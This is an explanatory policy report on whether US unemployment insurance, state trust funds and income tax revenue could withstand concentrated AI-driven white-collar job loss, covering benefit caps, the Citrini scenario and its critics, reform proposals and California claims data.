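# Whether Unemployment Insurance and Tax Systems Can Absorb Concentrated White-Collar Job Loss

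## How unemployment insurance and income taxes work

In the United States, unemployment insurance (UI) pays laid-off workers part of their former wage for a limited time. The federal government and the states run it jointly, and employers fund it through payroll taxes. The federal income tax raises more revenue than any other federal tax and takes a larger share of high incomes than of low ones. When people lose their jobs, UI pays out more and the income tax brings in less.

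White-collar displacement means involuntary job loss, or the loss of openings, in office and professional work. It is concentrated when it falls mainly on a few well-paid occupations, industries or cities. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this once-remote possibility a policy question. In October 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* called for larger and longer unemployment benefits so that the safety net would be ready for whatever AI does to jobs.

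### From the layoff to the last check

A hypothetical analyst in California, single and earning $200,000 a year, loses her job in November 2026 and files an unemployment claim that month. Federal law sets the broad rules for her benefits, and California, like every other state, sets the details. As a result, the country has 53 different programs, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026).

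To collect unemployment insurance, a worker must have lost her job through no fault of her own, be able and available to work, and be looking for a job. She must also have earned enough beforehand. Almost all states measure those earnings over a "base period", the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim in November 2026, the base period is July 2025 to June 2026, and her pay since then does not count. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Monetary Entitlement* puts the lag between the base period and the claim at up to six months. Many states will look at more recent quarters if a worker did not earn enough in the base period.

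The analyst easily meets the earnings test, since California requires only $1,300 in the highest-earning quarter. A graduate whom no firm has hired has no recent earnings and so gets no benefit, which means UI does not respond at all when white-collar displacement takes the form of fewer job openings. UI also generally excludes the self-employed, including many freelance writers, designers and consultants.

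Next comes the weekly amount. California takes the quarter in which she earned most, here $50,000, and divides it by a number between 23 and 26, with 26 applying to all but low earners. A quarter has 13 weeks, so one twenty-sixth of a quarter's pay is half a week's pay. Most states aim at about half. For the analyst the formula gives $1,923 a week, but California also sets a benefit cap, the most it pays any claimant per week, and the cap is $450, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) records. If w is former weekly pay and C is the cap, a half-pay formula works like this:

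weekly benefit = the smaller of w/2 and C

replacement rate = the smaller of 1/2 and C/w

The replacement rate, the weekly benefit divided by former weekly pay, therefore stays at one half until pay reaches twice the cap, then falls as pay rises. In California it starts to fall at $900 a week, or $46,800 a year, so a clerk who earned $50,000 and the analyst who earned $200,000 receive the same weekly benefit. The National Employment Law Project's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefit Amount Definitions* notes that no federal standard governs how much a state must pay.

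Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. Some stop much sooner (Florida's limit can be as low as 12 weeks), and Massachusetts can go to 30. The analyst gets the full 26 weeks, $11,700 in all, and her last check arrives in May 2027. She cannot file a new claim until her "benefit year" runs out in November 2027, and even then federal law bars her from more regular UI if she has not worked since the first claim began.

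A permanent program, Extended Benefits, can add 13 or 20 weeks of benefits at the same weekly amount. A state must pay them when its insured unemployment rate (roughly, the share of UI-covered workers drawing benefits) averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years. States may add other triggers, such as a total unemployment rate that is at least 6.5 percent and at least 110 percent of its level in either of those years. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) found that no state had paid these benefits for any week of unemployment since April 2022.

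Both parts of the trigger are poorly suited to concentrated job loss. The rate covers a whole state, so heavy layoffs among programmers and lawyers in one city may barely move it. Because the trigger also compares the rate with earlier years, unemployment that rises and then stays high will eventually stop meeting it. The terms are also harsher. A claimant who refuses "any work within such individual's capabilities" loses the benefit, and for an analyst that includes many jobs outside analysis.

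Any further benefits require a vote by Congress, which has created temporary extra benefits nine times since 1958, each time in response to a recession. A 2025 law bars states from paying certain federal unemployment benefits to anyone who earned more than $1 million in the base period.

### Where the benefit money comes from

Employers finance regular benefits through a state payroll tax on part of each worker's yearly pay, called the taxable wage base. Federal law sets the minimum base at $7,000. California uses that minimum, so the analyst's employer paid UI tax on only the first $7,000 of her $200,000. At California's top regular rate of 6.2 percent, the tax is $434 a year, the same as for a part-time cashier who earns $7,000. Washington State taxes the first $78,200. EY's *State unemployment insurance wage bases and tax rates for 2026* (2026) counts 28 jurisdictions where the base can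 rise each year without a vote. In the rest, the legislature has to act to raise it.

Under "experience rating", an employer's tax rate rises with the benefits its former workers draw, up to a maximum that the state sets (at least 5.4 percent, by federal law). The analyst's 26 weeks of benefits equal 27 years of tax on her job at the top rate. Insurance ordinarily uses many premiums to pay for a few claims, but a gap this large means the system relies heavily on claims staying few.

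The tax goes into the state's trust fund, its UI reserve at the U.S. Treasury. States are supposed to build up the fund in good years and draw on it in recessions, though no federal rule sets a minimum balance. The Department of Labor usually measures a fund's adequacy by its average high cost multiple, which is a ratio. The numerator is the fund's reserves as a share of the state's total wages that year. The denominator is benefit costs as a share of wages, averaged over the three costliest of the past twenty years. A state with reserves worth 1 percent of wages, whose three costliest years averaged 1.5 percent, has a multiple of 0.67. The recommended minimum is 1.0, which is enough to pay benefits for one year at that average high cost.

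The federal government also taxes employers, nominally at 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages. Employers get a credit of 5.4 percentage points if their state follows the federal rules and has no overdue federal loans. That leaves a tax of 0.6 percent, or at most $42 per worker. The money pays for running the system, half the cost of Extended Benefits (the states pay the other half) and loans to states whose unemployment funds run out.

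A state must keep paying regular benefits even when its fund is empty, so federal law lets it borrow through Title XII advances. The state owes interest unless it repays by the end of September of the same year and has met certain standards on reserves and taxes. If the loan is still outstanding on a second January 1 and the state has not repaid it by November 10 of that year, employers' federal tax credit shrinks by 0.3 percentage points. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026), the credit shrinks by another 0.3 points for every further year, with possible add-ons. Each 0.3-point cut costs $21 per worker, and all taxable employers in the state pay it, including those that laid off nobody.

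Benefits can continue after a UI fund runs out of money, but this creates a debt that employers repay through higher taxes on jobs, possibly while hiring is still weak.

### What the Treasury loses when a salary goes

The federal income tax is progressive, meaning that its rates rise with income. The marginal rate is the rate on the next dollar earned, and the average rate is total tax divided by total income.

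In 2026, a single person pays no federal income tax on the first $16,100 of income, the standard deduction listed in CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Adjusts Tax Brackets, Standard Deduction for 2026*. Under the IRS (2025) schedule, the next $12,400 is taxed at 10 percent. The rate is then 12 percent until taxable income, which is income after the deduction, reaches $50,400. It is 22 percent from there to $105,700 and 24 percent up to $201,775, with higher brackets up to 37 percent.

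The analyst has taxable income of $183,900 and owes $36,734. Her marginal rate is 24 percent, and her average rate is about 18 percent of her total earnings. A worker earning $50,000 owes $3,820, an average rate below 8 percent. Four such workers together earn as much as the analyst but owe only $15,280, because each has a separate untaxed first portion of income and separate low brackets.

Payroll taxes, which finance Social Security and Medicare, work in the opposite direction. Employer and worker together pay 12.4 percent of wages to Social Security, up to a yearly ceiling of $184,500 in 2026, and 2.9 percent to Medicare, with no ceiling. The table puts the pieces side by side for single people who have no other income, take the standard deduction, and go without wages for a full year.

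| | One job at $200,000 | Four jobs at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax lost | $36,734 | $15,280 |
| Social Security tax lost | $22,878 | $24,800 |
| Medicare tax lost | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| All three | $65,412 | $45,880 |
| Most that regular UI pays in California | $11,700 | $46,800 |

Counting only income tax, losing the high-paid job costs the Treasury 2.4 times as much. Including payroll taxes narrows the ratio to about 1.4, and the payroll tax ceiling matters more at higher salaries. The last row shows the opposite pattern because the benefit cap makes the analyst cheap to insure. If a white-collar layoff wave replaced a blue-collar one with equal total wages, the strain would shift from the benefit fund to tax revenue.

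If software takes over an analyst's work, her former employer may keep what it saves on her salary as profit, pass it on in lower prices, or pay much of it to the software's supplier. Any profit is taxed differently from wages and at a different time. Corporations pay a flat 21 percent federal tax on profits after deductions. Their shareholders pay again on dividends and on gains from selling shares, mostly at 15 or 20 percent, with a 3.8 percent surcharge on high incomes. Employers withhold tax from wages every payday, but a gain on shares isn't taxed until the owner sells, and if the owner holds the shares until death, the gain may never be subject to income tax. The Treasury could therefore lose wage tax this year and collect tax on the matching profit years later, at a different rate, or not at all.

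### Why states cut while Washington borrows

The federal government can cover such a gap by borrowing, and it borrows heavily even in good times. The Congressional Budget Office projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal year 2026. States have much less room to borrow. Every state except Vermont has some legal requirement to balance its operating budget, which pays for schools, salaries and Medicaid, and Vermont balances its budget by tradition.

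State budgets can fairly be described as roughly balanced, because balanced budget rules vary by state and leave room for exceptions. According to the Tax Policy Center's *What are state balanced budget requirements and how do they work?*, in 2021 the governor had to submit a balanced budget in 45 states, the legislature had to pass one in 44, and 35 states could not carry a deficit into the next year. States usually leave capital projects and pension funds outside the rules. They can also get around the rules, for example by pushing the last payroll of one fiscal year into the first month of the next, which saves money only once. The rules often permit short-term borrowing and lack formal enforcement, according to *Budget Institutions and Fiscal Policy in the U.S. States*, a survey of the research.

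Even so, balanced-budget rules constrain states. Those with strict rules adjust taxes and spending faster when a deficit opens, and in recent downturns they relied more on spending cuts than on tax increases. A rainy day fund, a reserve for years when revenue falls, can delay these adjustments. UI benefits are a partial exception because they come out of the trust fund, not the operating budget. A state can borrow from the federal government to pay them even if it may not borrow to pay teachers.

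### Systems that are meant to react

Economists call the income tax and UI automatic stabilizers. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* defines these as the parts of federal revenue and spending that rise or fall with the business cycle without new legislation. When layoffs rise and incomes drop, people owe less tax and more of them draw benefits. Households can then spend more than they otherwise could, which makes the recession shallower. The fall in tax revenue during a recession is therefore partly intended.

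Taxes account for about three-quarters of the total effect of federal automatic stabilizers over half a century, according to Brookings' *What are automatic stabilizers?* From 2009 to 2012, after the financial crisis, the stabilizers lowered revenue by 1.2 percent of potential GDP (what the economy could produce at full capacity) and raised spending by 0.6 percent. But one estimate in the Tax Policy Center's *What are automatic stabilizers and how do they work?* finds a dollar of UI eight times as effective as a dollar of tax relief, because the unemployed spend more of what they get. Brookings also reports an estimate that discretionary cuts by states and localities fully offset their own stabilizers from 1980 to 2018.

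The Congressional Budget Office estimates the revenue side of this design from the shortfall in output and the spending side from the rise in unemployment. In an ordinary recession, output falls and unemployment rises together, but AI could raise unemployment among office workers while output keeps growing. Revenue would then depend less on the size of the economy than on whether its income goes to wages or profit. Trust funds also refill and tax receipts recover only once people return to work at close to their old pay, which displaced professionals may not regain.

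The analyst's layoff costs the Treasury more than that of any of the $50,000 workers, and UI replaces a far smaller share of her earnings. The question is what happens to households, state funds and public budgets when a large share of the newly unemployed are workers like her.

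## Three views on whether the systems would cope

Most of the public argument about AI and jobs concerns the economy as a whole, and unemployment insurance and taxes come up late or not at all. The three main views are therefore drawn from people who were mostly arguing about something else. Some expect benefits and tax revenue to fail together, each making the other's problems worse. Others expect both systems to come under strain and recover, as they do in recessions. A third group thinks the systems would cope only if Congress and the states changed them first.

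### The case that they fail together

The pessimists' argument runs through household spending:

1. AI replaces well-paid office work within a few years, at many firms at once.
2. The people who lose those jobs can't find others near their old pay, because AI keeps getting better at the work they would move into.
3. Unemployment benefits make up little of the loss and stop after about six months.
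4. Well-paid households do a large share of consumer spending, so when they cut back, firms that never replaced anyone with AI lose sales and lay people off too.
5. Each layoff lowers tax receipts and raises benefit costs. States that must balance their budgets then cut spending, which costs more jobs.

At the third step, the benefit cap limits the California analyst's income to $450 a week, down from about $3,850. Her tax bill also falls, which offsets part of the loss, but that doesn't help much with a mortgage once her pay has stopped.

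If firms can see this coming, they might be expected to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model to show why they wouldn't. It has N identical firms selling the same product. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves s, the wage w minus the cost of the AI. It also destroys some demand, because the worker was somebody's customer:

demand lost per job = ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

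Here λ is the share of income that workers spend on the product, and η is the share of the lost wage that a new job, benefits or other sources replace. All the firms sell at one market price, so the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales and its rivals bear the rest. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how much harder. As long as the answers fall between 0 and 1, the share of jobs automated is:

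what each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N)/k

what would maximize the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between how much firms automate and how much would serve their joint interest widens as the number of competitors grows. A firm gains nothing by holding back alone, because its best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. In an illustrative case, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and other sources replace 30 percent of lost pay. With very many competitors, firms in this case automate twice as much as would serve their joint interest.

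Unemployment insurance enters this model through η. A Californian who earned $50,000, draws 26 weeks of benefits and finds no work for a year recovers about 23 percent of a year's pay. The analyst recovers under 6 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, firms automate about 2.2 times the joint optimum for jobs like the $50,000 one and about 3 times for jobs like the analyst's. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a benefit cap matters more when the lost jobs pay well.

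The baseline model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing on the product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions, the gap shrinks or starts later but doesn't close. The model still covers only one sector, and money that people stop spending there may go elsewhere. It shows why firms would overshoot but doesn't show how far or how fast they would go.

### The Citrini scenario and its critics

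The best-known and most extreme version of the argument is *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a memo written as if looking back from June 2028. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it on February 22, 2026. Stocks fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of the fall to the memo. The memo's writers call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and say they are certain that parts of it won't happen.

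In the story, AI coding agents let companies build software they used to buy. Software vendors lose customers, cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Other firms with big office payrolls follow. One firm that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall. Laid-off professionals live on their savings for two or three quarters, which hides the damage, then cut their spending.

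In Citrini Research's scenario, unemployment is 10.2 percent by June 2028 and the S&P 500 stock index is 38 percent below its peak. Federal receipts are running 12 percent below the Congressional Budget Office's projections, and labor's share of GDP has fallen from 56 to 46 percent in four years. Investors begin to price in some risk that states dependent on income tax will default.

All this rests on strong assumptions, most of them stated openly. One is that AI improves at the tasks displaced workers would turn to, so new roles are few and pay badly. Another is that AI costs very little, with an agent doing the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. The argument also assumes that white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending, that the federal government responds too slowly to matter, and that interest-rate cuts don't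 help because tight credit isn't the cause.

Some of the memo's figures are consistent only under further assumptions. In the memo, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. If white-collar workers do 75 percent of that spending, laying off 2 percent of them, with average spending, would reduce the total by 1.5 percent at most. A 3 to 4 percent drop requires that the people laid off spent far more than their colleagues, or that the colleagues who kept their jobs cut back out of fear, and the memo assumes both.

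The memo's unemployment figure of 10.2 percent is harder to reach. The rate was about 4.3 percent when the memo came out, so roughly six more people in every hundred in the labor force would have to be out of work. Yet many of the displaced professionals in its scenario find worse jobs and no longer count as unemployed. The memo's example is a product manager on $180,000 who searches for six months and then drives for Uber for $45,000.

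Her new work still leaves the government with less tax revenue. If she is single with no other income, and the $45,000 is treated as ordinary pay, her federal income tax on the 2026 schedule drops from $31,934 to $3,220. Her tax falls by nine-tenths, though her pay falls by only three-quarters. In most states her unemployment benefits would run out at about the time she starts driving, and because she would be self-employed, she may not qualify for benefits if she loses that work.

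Economists replied within days, and they mostly disputed the spiral. The memo uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objected that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If labor's share falls by ten points, owners receive those ten points, consume some and save the rest, and the savings finance investment. In the memo's own scenario, technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026), made the same point about profits, which owners can reinvest, spend or pay in tax.

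The accounting rule means that someone earns all output, but it doesn't rule out a recession, in which output and income fall together. The memo's economy is in one by mid-2027. The outcome depends on whether owners' extra spending and investment replace what workers stop spending. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes a model in which they don't. Income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who spend less of it, and wages adjust slowly, so demand falls short. But in that model, the slump arises when governments and central banks fail to react. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, considers a harsher case in which owners already have about all they want, and lower prices no longer tempt them to buy more.

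Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, expects falling prices to offset most of the damage. If AI makes some services much cheaper, everyone outside the disrupted industries can afford more and spends more. He couldn't think of a case in which a technology that wrecked an industry also caused an economic crisis. Streaming wiped out video rental stores without causing a crisis, and the technology boom of the 1990s brought a recession only when it ended. The one exception he allows is that losers with heavy debts might cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs, but he sees no evidence for that.

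The memo's candidate for such debt is the $13 trillion mortgage market, where lenders assumed that borrowers would keep their incomes for decades. But its account of reliable borrowers falling behind is fictional, so whether Krugman's exception applies depends on how much the exposed workers actually owe. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith complained that the memo has no explicit model to check. He saw two ways an AI boom could crash the economy, but thought that neither was very likely and that governments would know how to respond.

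Albrecht's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people do best to specialize in whatever they give up least to produce. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at in-person care. To provide the care a person gives in an hour, the AI would give up coding that would take a person ten hours, while the person would give up only one hour of coding. It therefore makes sense for the person to provide the care, even though the AI is better at both jobs. This is a good reason to expect that people will have work, but it doesn't guarantee their pay, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in some tasks.

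The tax system depends on pay. The critics argue well against the claim that demand must collapse, but their arguments are much less reassuring about tax revenue. Albrecht himself calls a ten-point fall in labor's share "a massive shift". Because the tax code treats profits differently from pay, such a shift could leave revenue short even without a recession.

According to Citadel Securities, a lasting collapse in national demand would require AI adoption to speed up sharply, AI to replace nearly all labor, computing power to grow without limit, governments to do nothing, and profits to have few investment opportunities. The critics are right that the memo doesn't establish these conditions, but a single state's unemployment trust fund could run out of money under much less extreme ones.

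### The case that they largely cope

The optimists, few of whom mention unemployment insurance, argue that displacement will be slow, that the workers affected can support themselves better than most, and that a richer economy will cover the remaining costs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the most careful statement about the pace of AI's effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

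Unemployment insurance would cope much better if the layoffs came slowly. Suppose AI displaces a million professionals and each draws benefits for 26 weeks. If the layoffs all come within two years, about 250,000 of these people are drawing benefits at any time, compared with 50,000 if the layoffs are spread over ten years. The slower pace also gives employers' tax rates time to rise and trust funds time to refill.

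That inference goes beyond what Kapoor and colleagues wrote, since their essay doesn't discuss unemployment insurance or taxes. Their views also fit poorly with leaving the systems alone, because they say existing institutions need serious reform and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

Citadel Securities also argues that computing power sets a physical limit on automation. Replacing office work on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, and rising demand would push up its price. Workers would keep their jobs wherever AI cost more than they do. Two months later, Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that computing needs grow with the square of a task's complexity, which would make the most complex office work the most expensive to automate.

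In February 2026 Citadel Securities could also point to stable daily use of AI at work and an 11 percent rise over the year in job postings for software engineers. Those figures describe the start of the year. The usage survey asks people how often they use AI, so it may also miss firms that hand whole tasks to AI agents and have fewer workers left to ask.

Fofanah (2026) examines re-employment in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, which simulates a labor market where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs eliminate more jobs than reduced hiring does, but most of the people laid off find work again. When AI costs as much as a person, firms lay off nobody, but unemployment rises by 9.2 points because they hire fewer people. Cheaper AI raises unemployment less because it lets firms expand. How many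 jobs survive depends on demand elasticity, which is how much more customers buy when prices fall.

A simulation can't show which case the United States is in, but the difference matters because UI serves dismissed workers who soon find new jobs far better than graduates whom nobody hires. In June, the magazine Reason (2026) made a similar distinction, with rough estimates. Large mid-career layoffs, which had not happened, might leave 2 million to 3 million people at a time needing benefits. A drop in entry-level openings, which was beginning, might push 4 million to 5 million younger workers into lower-paid jobs or out of work. By this account, the shock that had begun was the one that doesn't show up in UI claims.

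The evidence on savings is more direct. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the workforce, on how well their workers could manage a job change. Papanikolaou (2025), who discussed the research at a conference, lists the score's four components as readily available savings, age, local population density and how well skills transfer. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-median capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are poorly placed to adapt.

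So about seven in ten of the most exposed workers look better prepared than the typical American worker. This is the optimists' best evidence, but it has two limits. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of a job AI could do, so the study doesn't show who will lose work or find it again. And two of the four ingredients could lose their value in a concentrated shock. Skills that transfer from programming to data analysis don't help if AI cuts jobs in both at once, and a city full of similar employers helps job seekers only while those employers are hiring.

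Savings also protect the household more than the government. A laid-off lawyer who lives on savings keeps buying things, which weakens the downward spiral in spending, but she pays very little income tax.

Some expect growth to cover that gap. Third Way, a think tank, explains that if AI makes firms more productive, the economy can grow faster, incomes can rise, and the tax base can grow with them. It adds that income could instead move from workers to investors and be taxed differently. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* describes, with open skepticism, the administration's position that an AI boom will bring in enough revenue to make belt-tightening unnecessary. The Congressional Budget Office, which assumes a smaller productivity gain from AI, projects that federal debt will rise from 99 percent of GDP to 120 percent by 2036.

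If labor's share of GDP fell from 56 to 46 percent, as in the Citrini memo, the economy would have to grow by roughly 22 percent to keep total pay the same. That would take about ten years at 2 percent annual growth, or five at 4 percent. Revenue could recover sooner, since profits also bring in some tax. But in the memo the share falls in only four years, and 2 percent annual growth over that time would make the economy about 8 percent larger.

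### The case for changing them first

The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for low-paid and unemployed workers, says that the case for reforming UI first doesn't depend on how bad the shock will be. Its argument starts with the pandemic, when Congress responded to mass unemployment with a patchwork of new programs instead of repairing the existing one. Bipartisan commissions had recommended repairs in 1980 and 1996. NELP concludes that Congress addresses UI only in a crisis, when there is no time to do it properly, and that adding new benefits to the present system would be like building a house on "a broken foundation".

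History supports the first half of that, since Congress has voted temporary extra benefits only in response to recessions. But NELP is mainly concerned with workers the system shuts out altogether, especially the most vulnerable. A reform that covered all of them could still leave the analyst with $450 a week. A state could fix access or lift the cap without doing both.

Tax reformers focus on revenue. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, start from the fact that most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Some of a displaced worker's wage may also go untaxed at home because it becomes profit for a foreign company or lower prices for consumers. Losing profits abroad should matter less in the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies.

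They simulated an average rich country under six sets of assumptions. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the best case and falls 15 percent in the worst. Subtracting the cost of support for displaced workers makes the worst-case decline 28 percent. They say these results are not predictions, and they prescribe no particular tax. They warn that governments that wait for proof of mass displacement may have only drastic options left, such as austerity or default.

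*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a RAND study that also models scenarios without forecasting one, likewise recommends less dependence on labor income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to tax automation itself to slow firms' adoption of it. They find that neither capital income taxes nor a universal basic income would do this. Those policies might still raise money or support incomes, which is what the fiscal reformers want.

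A state that lifted its cap on benefits and changed nothing else would drain its trust fund faster in the shock it was preparing for. UI reform and tax reform depend on each other more than their advocates tend to say. Fixing UI makes sense for ordinary recessions, whatever effect AI has on jobs. Moving taxes off wages is a larger change, and the case for it is much stronger if labor's share of income falls.

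### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute comes down to facts that people can check, at least in part:

- How fast does AI remove office jobs, and does it do so through layoffs or through openings that never appear? Layoffs load the benefit system. Missing openings bypass it and cost the Treasury slowly.
- How much of a professional's former pay do benefits replace once the cap applies, and how long can savings cover the rest? The spending collapse needs both answers to be "not much".
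- How many claims could state trust funds pay before they had to borrow? Capped claims are cheap, so a fund might survive a white-collar shock that its claimants don't.
- Where do the lost wages go? The possibilities include other workers' pay, profits that the United States taxes, profits that it doesn't, and lower prices. Krugman's argument about demand works well with lower prices, and the income tax does not.
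- Which states and cities depend most on the incomes of exposed professionals? National revenue could hold up while a few places with high earners, progressive income taxes and balanced-budget rules made deep cuts.
- Does this shock resemble earlier ones? Albrecht points out that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived, because cheaper branches meant more branches. Citrini Research's reply is that every earlier technology created jobs that only a person could do. The long record of displaced factory workers can test a narrower point, which is how often people who lose good jobs get back to their old pay.

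## What the data show about white-collar job loss so far

A wave of white-collar layoffs would quickly raise unemployment insurance claims, because people usually file within weeks of losing a job. No such wave had arrived by late 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Americans were filing about 195,000 new claims a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of their employees.

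The unemployment rate was also low in November, at 4.0 percent. It fell that month even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who stop looking for work, including graduates who give up on finding an office job, no longer count as unemployed.

Companies rarely blame AI when they lay people off. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3 percent of September's layoffs. The stated reasons aren't very reliable, though. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies announced job cuts, found that employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. That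 thirtyfold drop is too large to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace workers.

Goldman's count also leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill. As of June, its separate estimate of AI's net effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, more than twice the average number of announced AI layoffs. Construction jobs tied to data centers, which are 319,000 above trend, partly offset this loss in the national totals. Few laid-off analysts can take those jobs, which end once the data centers are built.

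### How California matches claims to AI exposure

The best evidence on who is filing for unemployment comes from California. In June 2026, the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, launched a tracker with the state's Employment Development Department. It sorts new claims by how exposed each claimant's last occupation is to AI.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) divides claims into three groups by how exposed the claimant's last occupation is to AI. Claimants pick that occupation from a drop-down list, and each occupation has an exposure score. The "high" group covers the top quarter of scores and includes software developers and customer service representatives. Truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter.

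They score occupations in two ways:

- Potential exposure estimates what AI could do. Human raters, with ChatGPT as a second opinion, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each of 19,265 tasks takes. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if it couldn't. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more important tasks counting for more. An occupation with three equally important tasks that score 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.5.
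- Observed exposure estimates what people use AI for. It takes conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and works out how much of that use goes to each occupation's tasks.

Measures of potential and observed AI exposure can differ a lot. In a technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues list computer programmers at 95 percent potential exposure and about 6 percent of observed Claude use. Data entry keyers have 89 percent potential exposure but account for only 0.02 percent of Claude use. Observed exposure leans toward software because programmers use Claude heavily, while potential exposure includes jobs where nobody may have adopted AI yet. Neither measure can show why a particular employer laid someone off.

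The occupation codes make the exposure measure somewhat less precise. One code groups bookkeepers, bank tellers and stock clerks, and its average potential score is 0.53. The cut-off for high exposure is 0.49, so a stock clerk who files under that code counts as highly exposed, even though stock clerks alone score 0.18. Errors like this make a real AI effect harder to detect.

### What the California claims show

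Hyman and colleagues found no sign of a statewide surge in claims through May 2026. Workers in highly exposed occupations filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the increase isn't statistically significant. Claims from the three exposure groups have moved roughly in parallel since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The method can detect AI layoffs. The researchers examined six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims from those firms ran at around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, and workers highly exposed to AI filed a disproportionate share. About 58 percent of the people laid off filed within ten weeks. Claims therefore substantially undercount even a clear mass layoff, though a large one still shows up in the data.

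Two groups did see a lasting increase in claims. Monthly claims from workers with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half and stayed elevated compared with the rest of the state. Claims from exposed occupations also rose in the information and professional services industries, which include much of the tech sector.

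The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that AI affected jobs first in the places where it is built. Claims from exposed graduates peaked only eight months after ChatGPT's release, then fell while AI became far more capable. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants started rising several months before the release. Tech companies had hired heavily during the pandemic's remote-work boom and were cutting back.

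Hyman and colleagues accept that explanation for the 2023 jump but find it less convincing for the elevated claims in 2025 and 2026, and say AI's effects may be starting to appear. If so, the effects were still small. The exposed graduates filed about 3,000 more claims a month in May 2026 than in November 2022, in a state where all highly exposed occupations together produced roughly 52,000.

In October, unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 on the potential measure, according to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). Every monthly change since July has been within the normal range.

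### Where hiring has fallen

National survey results are similar to the statewide result. The Budget Lab at Yale's 2026 analysis of the government's monthly household survey found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). A Yale follow-up that allowed for other differences between exposed and less exposed occupations found the same. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

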